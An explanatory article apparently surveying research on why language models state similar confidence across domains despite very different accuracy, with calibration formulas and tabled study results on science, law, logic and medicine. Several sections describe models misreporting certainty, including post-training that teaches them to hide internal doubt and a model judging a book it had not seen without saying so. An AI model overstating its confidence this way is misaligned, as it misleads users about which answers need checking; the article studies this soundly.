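# Uniform confidence across domains as a sign of dishonesty in language models

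## What it means to sound equally sure in every domain

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People ask them about nearly everything, and they often sound about equally sure in every subject, though they are far more reliable in some than in others. This mismatch could be a kind of dishonesty, or a model could simply lack usable information about where it is weak. Telling the two apart requires a careful definition of "sounding sure" and a way to measure it.

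One of the roughly 13,700 school-level science questions that Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) collected in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* asks what makes global winds blow diagonally instead of straight north or south. The answer is the Coriolis effect, which any earth science textbook explains. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asks which of the 43 articles in Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law governs the transfer of data abroad. The answer is Article 29. If a chatbot answers "The Coriolis effect causes this" and "Article 26 governs cross-border transfers", it states both flatly, with no "I think" in either. A reader who doesn't already know the Saudi statute can't tell from the wording that the second answer is wrong.

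A domain is a subject area, such as science, law or medicine, or a type of task, such as logical reasoning, in which one can measure a model's accuracy separately. The boundaries between domains are partly a choice. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on fourteen kinds of question about American court cases, from whether a named case exists and who wrote its majority opinion up to what its central holding is. One could treat these as a single domain, law, or as fourteen domains.

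### Numbers, wording and internal probabilities

Expressed confidence is how sure a model presents itself as being, and it comes in two forms. The first, stated confidence, is a number, usually given on request. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, for example, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ask models for a number between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions, they ask for one number per option and rescale the numbers if they do not add up to 1.

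Most people never ask a model for a numerical confidence, so they see only its wording. "It is Article 29" and "It may be Article 29, but check the official text" make the same guess, but the first sounds more certain. Decisiveness is how sure a sentence sounds to a reader from its wording alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. To score many sentences, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the judge and shows it examples of hedging phrases with the scores human readers tend to give them.

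Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is by internal measures, whatever its text conveys. The most direct measure is the probability the model assigns to its answer. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, which brings this example back to 0.9.

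Another weakness of token probabilities is that they apply to an exact string of words, so "the Coriolis effect" and "the Coriolis force" get separate probabilities even though a marker would accept them as the same answer. Researchers can avoid this by sampling the model several times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Gani and colleagues do this with ten continuations from the same point in a model's reasoning. They also make one estimate from token probabilities and another that adds hidden states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The three estimates may disagree. High intrinsic confidence also does not make an answer true, since a model can produce the same wrong article number in all ten samples. Faithfulness is how well the wording fits the intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Gani and colleagues score it as one minus the gap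 between the confidence the wording expresses and the intrinsic confidence.

It matters which of these signals an experiment measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, and that users and downstream software see only the text. A stated confidence number may be learned rhetoric, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) puts it, with no internal uncertainty behind it. If a model writes "90%" after every answer, we therefore need further evidence to conclude anything about its internal state.

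### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, for every confidence level p:

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Checking this takes a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The recipe in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which credits the measure to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, is to sort the answers into equally wide bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

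ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0.15 means confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. The choice of bins affects the result. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, which separates claims of complete certainty from claims of 95%.

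The bars in the formula are absolute-value signs, so ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus mean accuracy, so its sign shows the direction of the error. A model with mean confidence of 85% and accuracy of 70% is overconfident by 15 points, and a negative result means underconfidence.

The Brier score works answer by answer, without bins:

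Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds only 0.01 to the sum, whereas a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. Suppose the model's true chance of being right on some kind of question is q and it states p. Its expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

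The term q(1 − q) depends only on how accurate the model is. The term (p − q)² penalizes misstating that accuracy and is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and developers can turn such a score into a training reward.

Discrimination, as distinct from calibration, is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so adding ten points to every stated confidence changes a model's calibration but not its AUROC.

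### One number for two domains

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. By the definition above, it is perfectly calibrated. But if its questions are split into two domains, the model may be overconfident in one and underconfident in the other.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in domain A and gets 90 right, then answers 100 in domain B and gets 50 right, stating 70% confidence in every answer. All 200 answers fall into one confidence bin, and 140 of them, or 70%, are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) and measured overconfidence are therefore both zero, even though the stated confidence is 20 points too low in domain A and 20 points too high in domain B. The errors cancel because the calculation groups answers only by confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*,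 trace the problem to the method's assumption that inputs with the same confidence are interchangeable, whatever they are about.

The model's Brier score is 0.13 in domain A and 0.29 in domain B, or 0.21 overall. A model that gave the same answers but stated 90% confidence in A and 50% in B would score 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each domain, as the formula for the expected score predicts. The overall score alone isn't enough to detect this gap, because a model that was right 70% of the time in both domains and always stated 70% would also score 0.21.

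The table compares five ways of attaching confidence to the same 200 answers. A plus sign means that the stated figure is too high.

| Stated confidence | Gap in A | Gap in B | Pooled ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% always | +5 points | +45 points | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% always | −20 points | +20 points | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 50% always | −40 points | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
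| 75% in A, 65% in B | −15 points | +15 points | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 90% in A, 50% in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The model that states 75% and 65% shifts its confidence in the right direction between domains, though not far enough. Its stated confidence is closer to its accuracy in both domains than that of the model that always states 70%, so its Brier score is better. But its pooled ECE is 0.15 rather than zero, because its answers fall into two bins and the errors no longer cancel. Ranking models by pooled ECE alone would therefore favor the model that doesn't distinguish between the domains.

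Domain-uniform confidence is confidence that changes little between domains even though accuracy changes a lot. The top three rows are the purest examples, each with an AUROC of 0.50. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also show in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but gives right and wrong answers identical scores.

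This matters most to someone who has time to check only half of the 200 answers. If the model gives the same confidence for every answer, whether 95%, 70% or 50%, they might as well choose at random, and they will find about 30 of the 60 errors. If it gives 90% in A and 50% in B, they would check everything in B and find 50.

Uniform hedging is therefore no more informative than uniform assurance. A chatbot that ends every reply with "I could be wrong, so please consult an expert" gives the same warning about the Coriolis effect and the Saudi statute, so the reader cannot tell which reply needs checking. Constant hedging may be safer if it leads people to check more of everything, but people soon learn to skip a warning that never varies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count both hedging on every response and assurance on every response as calibration failures. Good calibration across all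 domains combined also doesn't protect the individual user. Somebody who asks only domain B questions sees 70% each time and gets a wrong answer half the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* raises the concern that people may overtrust a precise number even when calibration is good in aggregate.

Measuring each domain separately reveals the problem. In the example, the ECE is 0.20 in both A and B. Multicalibration formally requires confidence to match accuracy within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, argue for it because a predictor can be calibrated over all questions and still be badly miscalibrated on the questions that matter most, such as medical ones.

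Measuring calibration separately for each domain can still hide errors within a domain. A model might be underconfident about the European Union's data protection law, which is covered extensively on the web, and overconfident about Saudi Arabia's, yet look well calibrated on "law" overall. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the regions where confidence goes wrong need not match any existing labels in the data. A finding that a model is calibrated in a domain therefore always depends on how someone defined that domain.

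### The stages of training

A model's accuracy and its way of talking both come from training, which usually runs in the stages that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and training adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with fragments of other web material.

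Everything after pretraining is called post-training. In the imitation stage, or instruction tuning, the model practises the same prediction task on carefully chosen questions with good answers, and so learns the form of an answer. In preference training, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score usually covers the whole answer, so it combines content and tone in a single number.

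Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check of correctness, which suits mathematics and programming. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some developers first train separate specialist models for different domains (more than ten for DeepSeek V4), then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. A model's manner in law may therefore have a different origin from its manner in mathematics.

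In the basic form of RLVR that Wang and colleagues describe, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence, and a wrong answer gets nothing even if the model hedged.

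## Three explanations of uniform confidence

A reward that ignores confidence gives a model no incentive to express doubt. Whether the model has any useful information about its own reliability is a separate question, and *Doctor Fry's Test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how hard it is to answer from the outside. The post asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it made of the description of a school headmaster's cricketing in a 1977 biography that seems to have no digital copy. The model found some school cricket records online and judged the biographer's account "slightly generous", without mentioning that it had no access to the book. When asked again, with a request for epistemic humility, one version of the model admitted this, but the others mostly gave similar answers and called them "cautious" or "tentative".

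The author suggests that models may be unable to determine what they don't know (limited self-knowledge), or that they may be able to but training has taught them to conceal it (trained misreporting). Researchers have developed both ideas much further. A third explanation, from the psychology of human judgment, is that confidence is a noisy signal that would vary less than accuracy in any case, and that some of the remaining pattern comes from how researchers ask models for their confidence.

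### Trained misreporting

On this view, a model has usable information about how likely it is to be right, but post-training teaches it to write as if it did not. The best evidence is that researchers can extract this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's hidden-state values to predict whether its answer is right. They train the probe on the model's answers to many questions, each marked right or wrong. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that on factual questions such a probe is well calibrated, while the confidence the same model states is too high. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes beat stated confidence in all three domains tested. They worked best on the middle layers, and calibration often got worse in the last layers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*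 (2026) calls the problem a "readout failure" rather than a limit on what the model can do.

Mechanisms inside the network may also explain uniform confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had small models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence. Where an answer was wrong, the researchers swapped in the correct one and asked for the rating again. In some cases the rating fell sharply, even though the new answer was correct. The researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the network raise the rating, and found that largely the same small set did so across different collections of questions. Damping those parts while the model gave its rating improved calibration. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes certainty as the network's default, which a small group of dedicated features has to override. If those features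 respond too weakly, the model sounds sure. Either mechanism could make a model sound as sure about Saudi law as about the Coriolis effect. But Zhao and colleagues studied only models that had already been instruction-tuned, so their result doesn't show that post-training built the mechanism.

The argument that training rewards overconfidence comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models to students who guess at hard exam questions. Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know an answer can earn a mark only by guessing. Developers who optimize for test scores therefore end up with models that guess. If tests in law and science use the same grading rule, it encourages unhedged answers in both.

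Trained misreporting predicts that base models vary their confidence more than post-trained models do, and that internal signals predict correctness better than stated confidence does. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that base models varied more in both stated confidence and token probabilities, while instruction-tuned models tended to bunch near the top on both. They describe stated confidence as a lossy channel that keeps some of the internal ranking of answers but loses much of it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that tuning raised confidence without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

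However, a model may fail to express its uncertainty even without post-training. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a classical Chinese language model trained only to predict text. Its internal uncertainty signal grew stronger throughout training, but its output never expressed uncertainty. One likely reason is that written text rarely expresses uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) notes that base models learn from authoritative internet text and seldom express doubt. Post-training may therefore reinforce a tendency that began in pretraining.

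### Limited self-knowledge

The opposing view is that a model is poor at telling where it is weak, so it has little self-knowledge to misreport. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, contrast models with human forecasters, who can improve by recording their predictions and checking how they turned out. A language model ordinarily has no such record. There is also no obvious reason why the network that produced an answer should be the best judge of it.

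Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a Llama model and a Qwen model to predict whether each of them would answer a question correctly. In one version, the predictor saw only the question, so that knowing more of the answers would not help. A model with private information about itself should have predicted its own results better than the other model could, but the two predicted each model's results about equally well.

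Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked many leading models whether they could solve particular problems. On factual questions, the answers largely followed a single scale of difficulty that all the models shared, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. After adjusting for overall ability, differences in confidence between two models barely predicted which would do better. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that mathematics had looked like an exception because reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were often solving the problem first and then reporting how it had gone.

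Moran and Whiting suggest that the shared scale follows surface features such as length and vocabulary. This could explain the wrong article number in the Saudi example. The question "Which article governs the transfer of data abroad?" is short and plainly worded, so it looks no harder than a question about winds.

Even examining the network's hidden states might not reveal the mistake. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that some false answers come from strong but misleading associations learned in pretraining, and that the network produces them much as it recalls true facts. Its hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true. If a model has seen "Article 26" beside "cross-border transfers" in the laws of other countries, it could give that number for Saudi Arabia while its hidden states look much as they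 do when it recalls a true fact.

Proponents of the trained misreporting explanation might reply that models withhold what they know about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests this on models' descriptions of their own behavior, using prompts that make an admission easier to disown. It finds some suppression, but removing it does not restore self-knowledge. A model's description of itself also fits other models about as well as it fits that model.

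If limited self-knowledge causes uniform confidence, both internal and stated signals of confidence should be weak, and a model's assessment of itself should resemble a general sense of how hard questions are. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) goes further, finding that most models' difficulty ratings for exam questions barely separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

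Still, a model doesn't need private information to adjust its confidence between domains. General information about language models, such as that they are bad at citing obscure statutes, would be enough. The shared scale would also be enough if it matched real difficulty, but Moran and Whiting found that it did so mostly on questions that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong.

The comparisons between models may also hide some self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a probe on one model's hidden states can predict another model's results. They therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, probes on a model's own hidden states predicted its results modestly better than probes on the other model's hidden states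 for factual questions, but no better for mathematics.

### Noise and measurement

Michael and colleagues start from a regularity in human judgment. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Let m be a model's average accuracy over all domains, a its accuracy in one domain, and c its mean confidence there. A simple version of the idea is

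c = m + b(a − m)

where b, between 0 and 1, is how strongly confidence responds. Overconfidence in the domain is then

c − a = (1 − b)(m − a)

This is positive wherever accuracy is below average and negative wherever it is above. In the earlier example, the model states 75% confidence where it is right 90% of the time and 65% where it is right 50% of the time, so b = 0.25. When b is zero, the model states the same confidence everywhere.

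A low b can arise without any exaggeration. If someone knows little about an exam, their best prediction of their score is close to their usual score, which will be too high if the exam is hard and too low if it is easy. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a similar theory by Don Moore (who also worked on the study by Michael and colleagues) and Paul Healy, in which people's estimates of their own performance lean towards the average and their estimates of other people's lean further still. This explanation requires a model's confidence to lean in the same way, because random errors around the right value would mostly cancel over the many questions in a domain.

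The noise explanation predicts underconfidence in easy domains, whereas training that simply pushed confidence upwards would produce overconfidence in every domain. But noise can't be the whole explanation either, because the errors in the formula cancel when averaged over domains, and Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on average. They suggest that models also miss relevant facts without any sign that something is missing, and that RLHF may add overconfidence if users prefer assured answers.

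This view also predicts that results will depend on how confidence is measured. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly pick from a few round numbers, and that the pattern depends on the design of the scale. A model that only states 90, 95 or 100 can't show much difference between domains, even if its internal confidence varies. Zhang and colleagues found that cues such as approval or criticism in the prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence on hard tasks.

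Internal signals have the same problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they computed its token probability. That text was either the bare question or the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. In a good number of cases, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked more reliable. A study's finding that one is more reliable than the other may therefore depend on its choice of prompt. Kim and Kang's result doesn't directly apply to probes on hidden states, which are a separate kind of evidence.

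### How the explanations combine

The three explanations are compatible, and the formula helps to show how. Suppose post-training adds a fixed amount k to confidence in every domain:

c = m + k + b(a − m)

A model with a large k and a small b sounds very sure everywhere and is most overconfident in its worst domains. The large k could come from training that rewards assurance. The small b is harder to interpret. The model may lack information about its weak domains, or it may have that information but express a narrow range of confidence because of post-training. Both explanations predict the same average confidence in each domain, so researchers have to look inside the model or compare it with its base version to tell which is right.

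Many researchers accept parts of more than one explanation. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can separate their true answers from their false ones well enough to eliminate errors, a view close to the limited self-knowledge explanation. But they think a model could still report its own uncertainty. It would only need to detect that its internal confidence in an answer is, say, 0.6 and choose words to match, such as "I'm not sure", whether or not 0.6 is the right figure. They compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, even though the doctor doesn't know everything. When a model is internally confident but wrong, they call the result an honest mistake, which only more knowledge can fix.

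This seems right, but it helps with uniform confidence only if the model's internal confidence drops in domains where it is weak. If its internal confidence is as high for "Article 26" as for the Coriolis effect, perfectly faithful wording would make both sound equally certain. Yona and colleagues also discuss the opposite position, that models represent the truth internally and researchers just need better probes. They are skeptical of this position because it assumes that one such representation covers even the most obscure facts.

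*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) takes the middle position that the pretrained model contains a weak confidence signal but does not express it faithfully. Moran and Whiting doubt models' self-knowledge, but they found that a crude classifier counting features such as hedging words in a model's reasoning often predicted the model's success better than its own yes-or-no judgment did. The reasoning therefore contained some information that the final judgment did not use. Moran and Whiting add that the all-or-nothing reward in RLVR favors overconfidence.

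Post-training might also cause the lack of self-knowledge. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that base models give low probabilities to answers they don't know and that post-training turns many of these into near-certainty. In that case, training not only teaches a model to hide its doubts but also removes much of the internal signal of doubt. The model might then report its internal state quite accurately and still mislead its users.

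### Where the explanations disagree

Four questions separate the explanations:

1. Does expressed confidence fall when accuracy falls from one domain to another, and are models underconfident in the domains they are best at? Underconfidence there would favor noise over a general push towards assurance.
2. Can internal signals separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and do they work as well in law as in mathematics? If they fail in the same domains as stated confidence, there is little for the model to misreport.
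3. Does post-training change only what a model expresses, or the internal signal too? Comparisons with base models can help here, provided the prompts don't create the difference.
4. Can a model learn to express its internal uncertainty in domains that its training did not cover? Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn a shortcut instead, such as hedging whenever a question names something rare, which would look like self-knowledge until the shortcut failed.

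## How far stated confidence follows accuracy across subjects

The most direct test of domain-uniform confidence is to compare a model's average stated confidence in each domain with its accuracy there. Michael and colleagues did this with preregistered analyses for 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right. The size of the gap depends on how the question sets are weighted. With equal weights, the study's tables yield about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy.

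Four of the sets are ordinary tests. SciQ has school science questions, including the one about the Coriolis effect. SAT-EN has reading-comprehension questions from the US college admission exam, BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the US law school admission exam, such as working out which students can give reports on which days. The other two sets are HaluEval, in which the model rates an answer it is given, and LifeEval, in which it predicts how long someone will live. The table averages the published results over the 11 models.

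| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ (trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| LifeEval (lifespans) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and most overconfident on logic, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. HaluEval needs separate treatment because the researchers fixed its accuracy by supplying about as many false answers as true ones, so a model could match that accuracy on average by saying 52% every time. HaluEval is more useful for exposing models that accept nearly any answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied answers an average confidence of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 gave them 54%.

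All 11 models were more accurate on the reading questions than on the trivia, yet all 11 stated higher confidence on the trivia. The response format may be partly responsible. The researchers asked for one number on each true-or-false trivia question, but on each reading question they asked for a probability for each of four options, which may lead a model to assign some probability to the wrong ones. However, the science questions used the same four-option format, and confidence on them was nine points higher than on reading. Perhaps a long literary passage looks harder than a one-line trivia question.

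The average for logic combines two very different groups. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, so logic was not a weak domain for them, and o3 was underconfident by 15 points. The other seven models solved between 29% and 45%, averaging 37% accuracy and 78% stated confidence. On science, the same seven averaged 96% accuracy and 91% stated confidence. Their accuracy differed by 58 points between the two domains but their confidence by only 13, or about 0.22 points of confidence per point of accuracy. This ratio is the responsiveness b from the earlier formula, which would be 1 if confidence followed accuracy fully.

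That estimate rests on few logic questions because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which cut the set from 230 to 86. The logic and science questions also differ in more than difficulty, including the number of answer options and the amount of text. The researchers therefore built their own test to isolate difficulty.

### LifeEval

In LifeEval, a model gets a person's sex and an age they have already reached, then guesses their age at death and estimates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, given an American man who has lived to at least 25, a model might guess 78, with a 35% chance of being within five years.

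No single death can settle whether 35% was a good figure. Michael and colleagues instead calculate the true chance from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the probability of dying at each age. If the guess is g and the margin is r years, the chance that the guess is close enough is

P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over every age i from g − r to g + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached the stated age survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that a person aged i dies at that age. The researchers use P as the model's accuracy on the question. They define difficulty as one minus the highest P that any guess could achieve, so a question on which the best guess has a 20% chance has a difficulty of 0.8.

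With this design, difficulty no longer depends on anyone's opinion of what is hard. Differences between models are also almost entirely differences in confidence, because the models' guesses were nearly as good as possible (most scored about 54%, and perfect guessing would have scored 57%).

With a one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average and the true rate was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% and the true rate was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46.3 points while accuracy rose by 82.4:

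b = (80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) ≈ 0.56

So stated confidence moved in the right direction, but only a little over half as far as it should have.

For each model, the researchers also fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty and reported its slope, the hard-easy coefficient. A model that always states the same confidence becomes one point more overconfident for every point of accuracy it loses, so its coefficient is 1. If its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy, its overconfidence stays constant and the coefficient is 0. The coefficient is therefore roughly 1 − b. A model that was 20 points overconfident on every question would also have a coefficient of 0, so a value near 0 doesn't by itself mean good calibration.

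Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996. Its average confidence was about 80% and hardly changed between a margin of one year and a margin of twenty. At the other end of the range, DeepSeek-R1 had a coefficient of 0.053, with average confidence of 57% and accuracy of 54%. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the answers, since the life tables are public. The researchers used another model to check the responses, and it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. A model that has memorized the table can take its confidence from the table instead of estimating it. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient was the same on responses with no sign of table use, but there were only 45 of them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better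 evidence because it showed clear use of the tables in just one of 751 responses, and its coefficient was still only 0.18.

LifeEval, however, varies difficulty rather than subject, and it is obvious that a guess is less likely to be right to within one year than to within twenty. Nothing in the question about cross-border transfers under Saudi law makes its difficulty similarly obvious. To check how much this matters, the table compares responsiveness in LifeEval with responsiveness between logic and science for each of the seven models that did badly on logic.

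| Model | Hard-easy coefficient | b in LifeEval | b between logic and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.782 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.604 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.327 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.180 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The last three models adjusted their confidence much more when the difficulty was clear from the question. On LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence closely followed the margin of error, but on logic puzzles it stated 81% confidence and solved 42%. A good LifeEval result is therefore poor evidence that a model will sound less sure in its weak subjects.

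### School and professional subjects

Tests that cover many academic subjects in one format allow a cleaner comparison. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 7,870 questions in nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer and the median stated confidence.

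The paper reports accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for each subject, but not mean confidence. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the two figures give a range for it. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was exactly accuracy plus ECE. The last column of the table shows mean confidence calculated on that assumption, using results from the first of five versions of the prompt.

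| Subject | Accuracy | ECE in points | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80.5% | 13.5 | 94% |
| Economics | 74.6% | 11.5 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 73.7% | 20.4 | 94% |
| Psychology | 73.2% | 19.3 | 93% |
| Computer science | 67.0% | 26.5 | 94% |
| Physics | 62.7% | 28.8 | 92% |
| History | 58.7% | 27.9 | 87% |
| Engineering | 39.0% | 49.2 | 88% |
| Law | 38.8% | 47.2 | 86% |

Accuracy varies by 42 percentage points across the nine subjects, but implied confidence varies by only eight. A straight line fitted to the subjects has a slope b of about 0.14. The reported Brier scores can be used to check the assumption. In law, a model that is right 38.8% of the time and always states 86% confidence has an expected Brier score of about 0.46, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.459.

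The prompt may have contributed, because the worked example in its biology version ends with a confidence of 0.95 and a model may copy the sort of number it has just seen. Still, law was one of the two worst subjects under all five wordings, with an ECE of 44 to 47 points, while biology stayed between 12 and 14.

Within science, stated confidence can also change little between subjects even when accuracy differs widely. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tests models on physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, so subjects can be compared at the same level. On high-school questions, Llama 3 70B got 60% right in physics and 90% in biology. By the same calculation, its stated confidence was about 88% in physics and between 88% and 92% in biology. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy differed by 41 points between these two subjects, and its confidence by at most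 two or three.

All three models in the study were nearly 60 points less accurate in expert chemistry than in high-school biology, the largest contrast between subjects. Implied confidence fell by at most 11 points for Llama, at most 8 for Claude, and between 8 and 14 for GPT-4o. The paper describes GPT-4o as the most sensitive of the three and suggests that the other two rely on a "standard" level of confidence.

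Stated confidence sometimes falls as accuracy rises. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, wrote factual questions on six topics, including rivers, languages, awards and political offices, and varied how many answers were acceptable. A question might ask for any one of several prize-winners, for example. With one acceptable answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48% of the time and stated 95% confidence. With six, it was right 62% of the time and stated 92%. Across topics, however, confidence was higher where accuracy was higher.

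The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on hard exams. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five models with three to seven billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. The models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly but stated confidence of roughly 85% to 98%, a gap of 60 to 78 points. On four easier tests, such as sorting news stories by topic, their stated confidence was about as well calibrated as their token probabilities. The amount of overconfidence varied by task because the models kept stating high confidence even when their accuracy was much lower.

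In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on medicine, a subject where a reader might most want a warning. The models answered 1,552 questions from the demanding Spanish exam for entry to specialist medical training. Their mean confidence was between 0.91 and 0.99, and their accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.76. The study measured intrinsic confidence, the probability a model assigned to the option it chose, and the researchers warn that stated confidence may behave differently. The results still suggest that overconfidence in medicine is not just a matter of what these models say.

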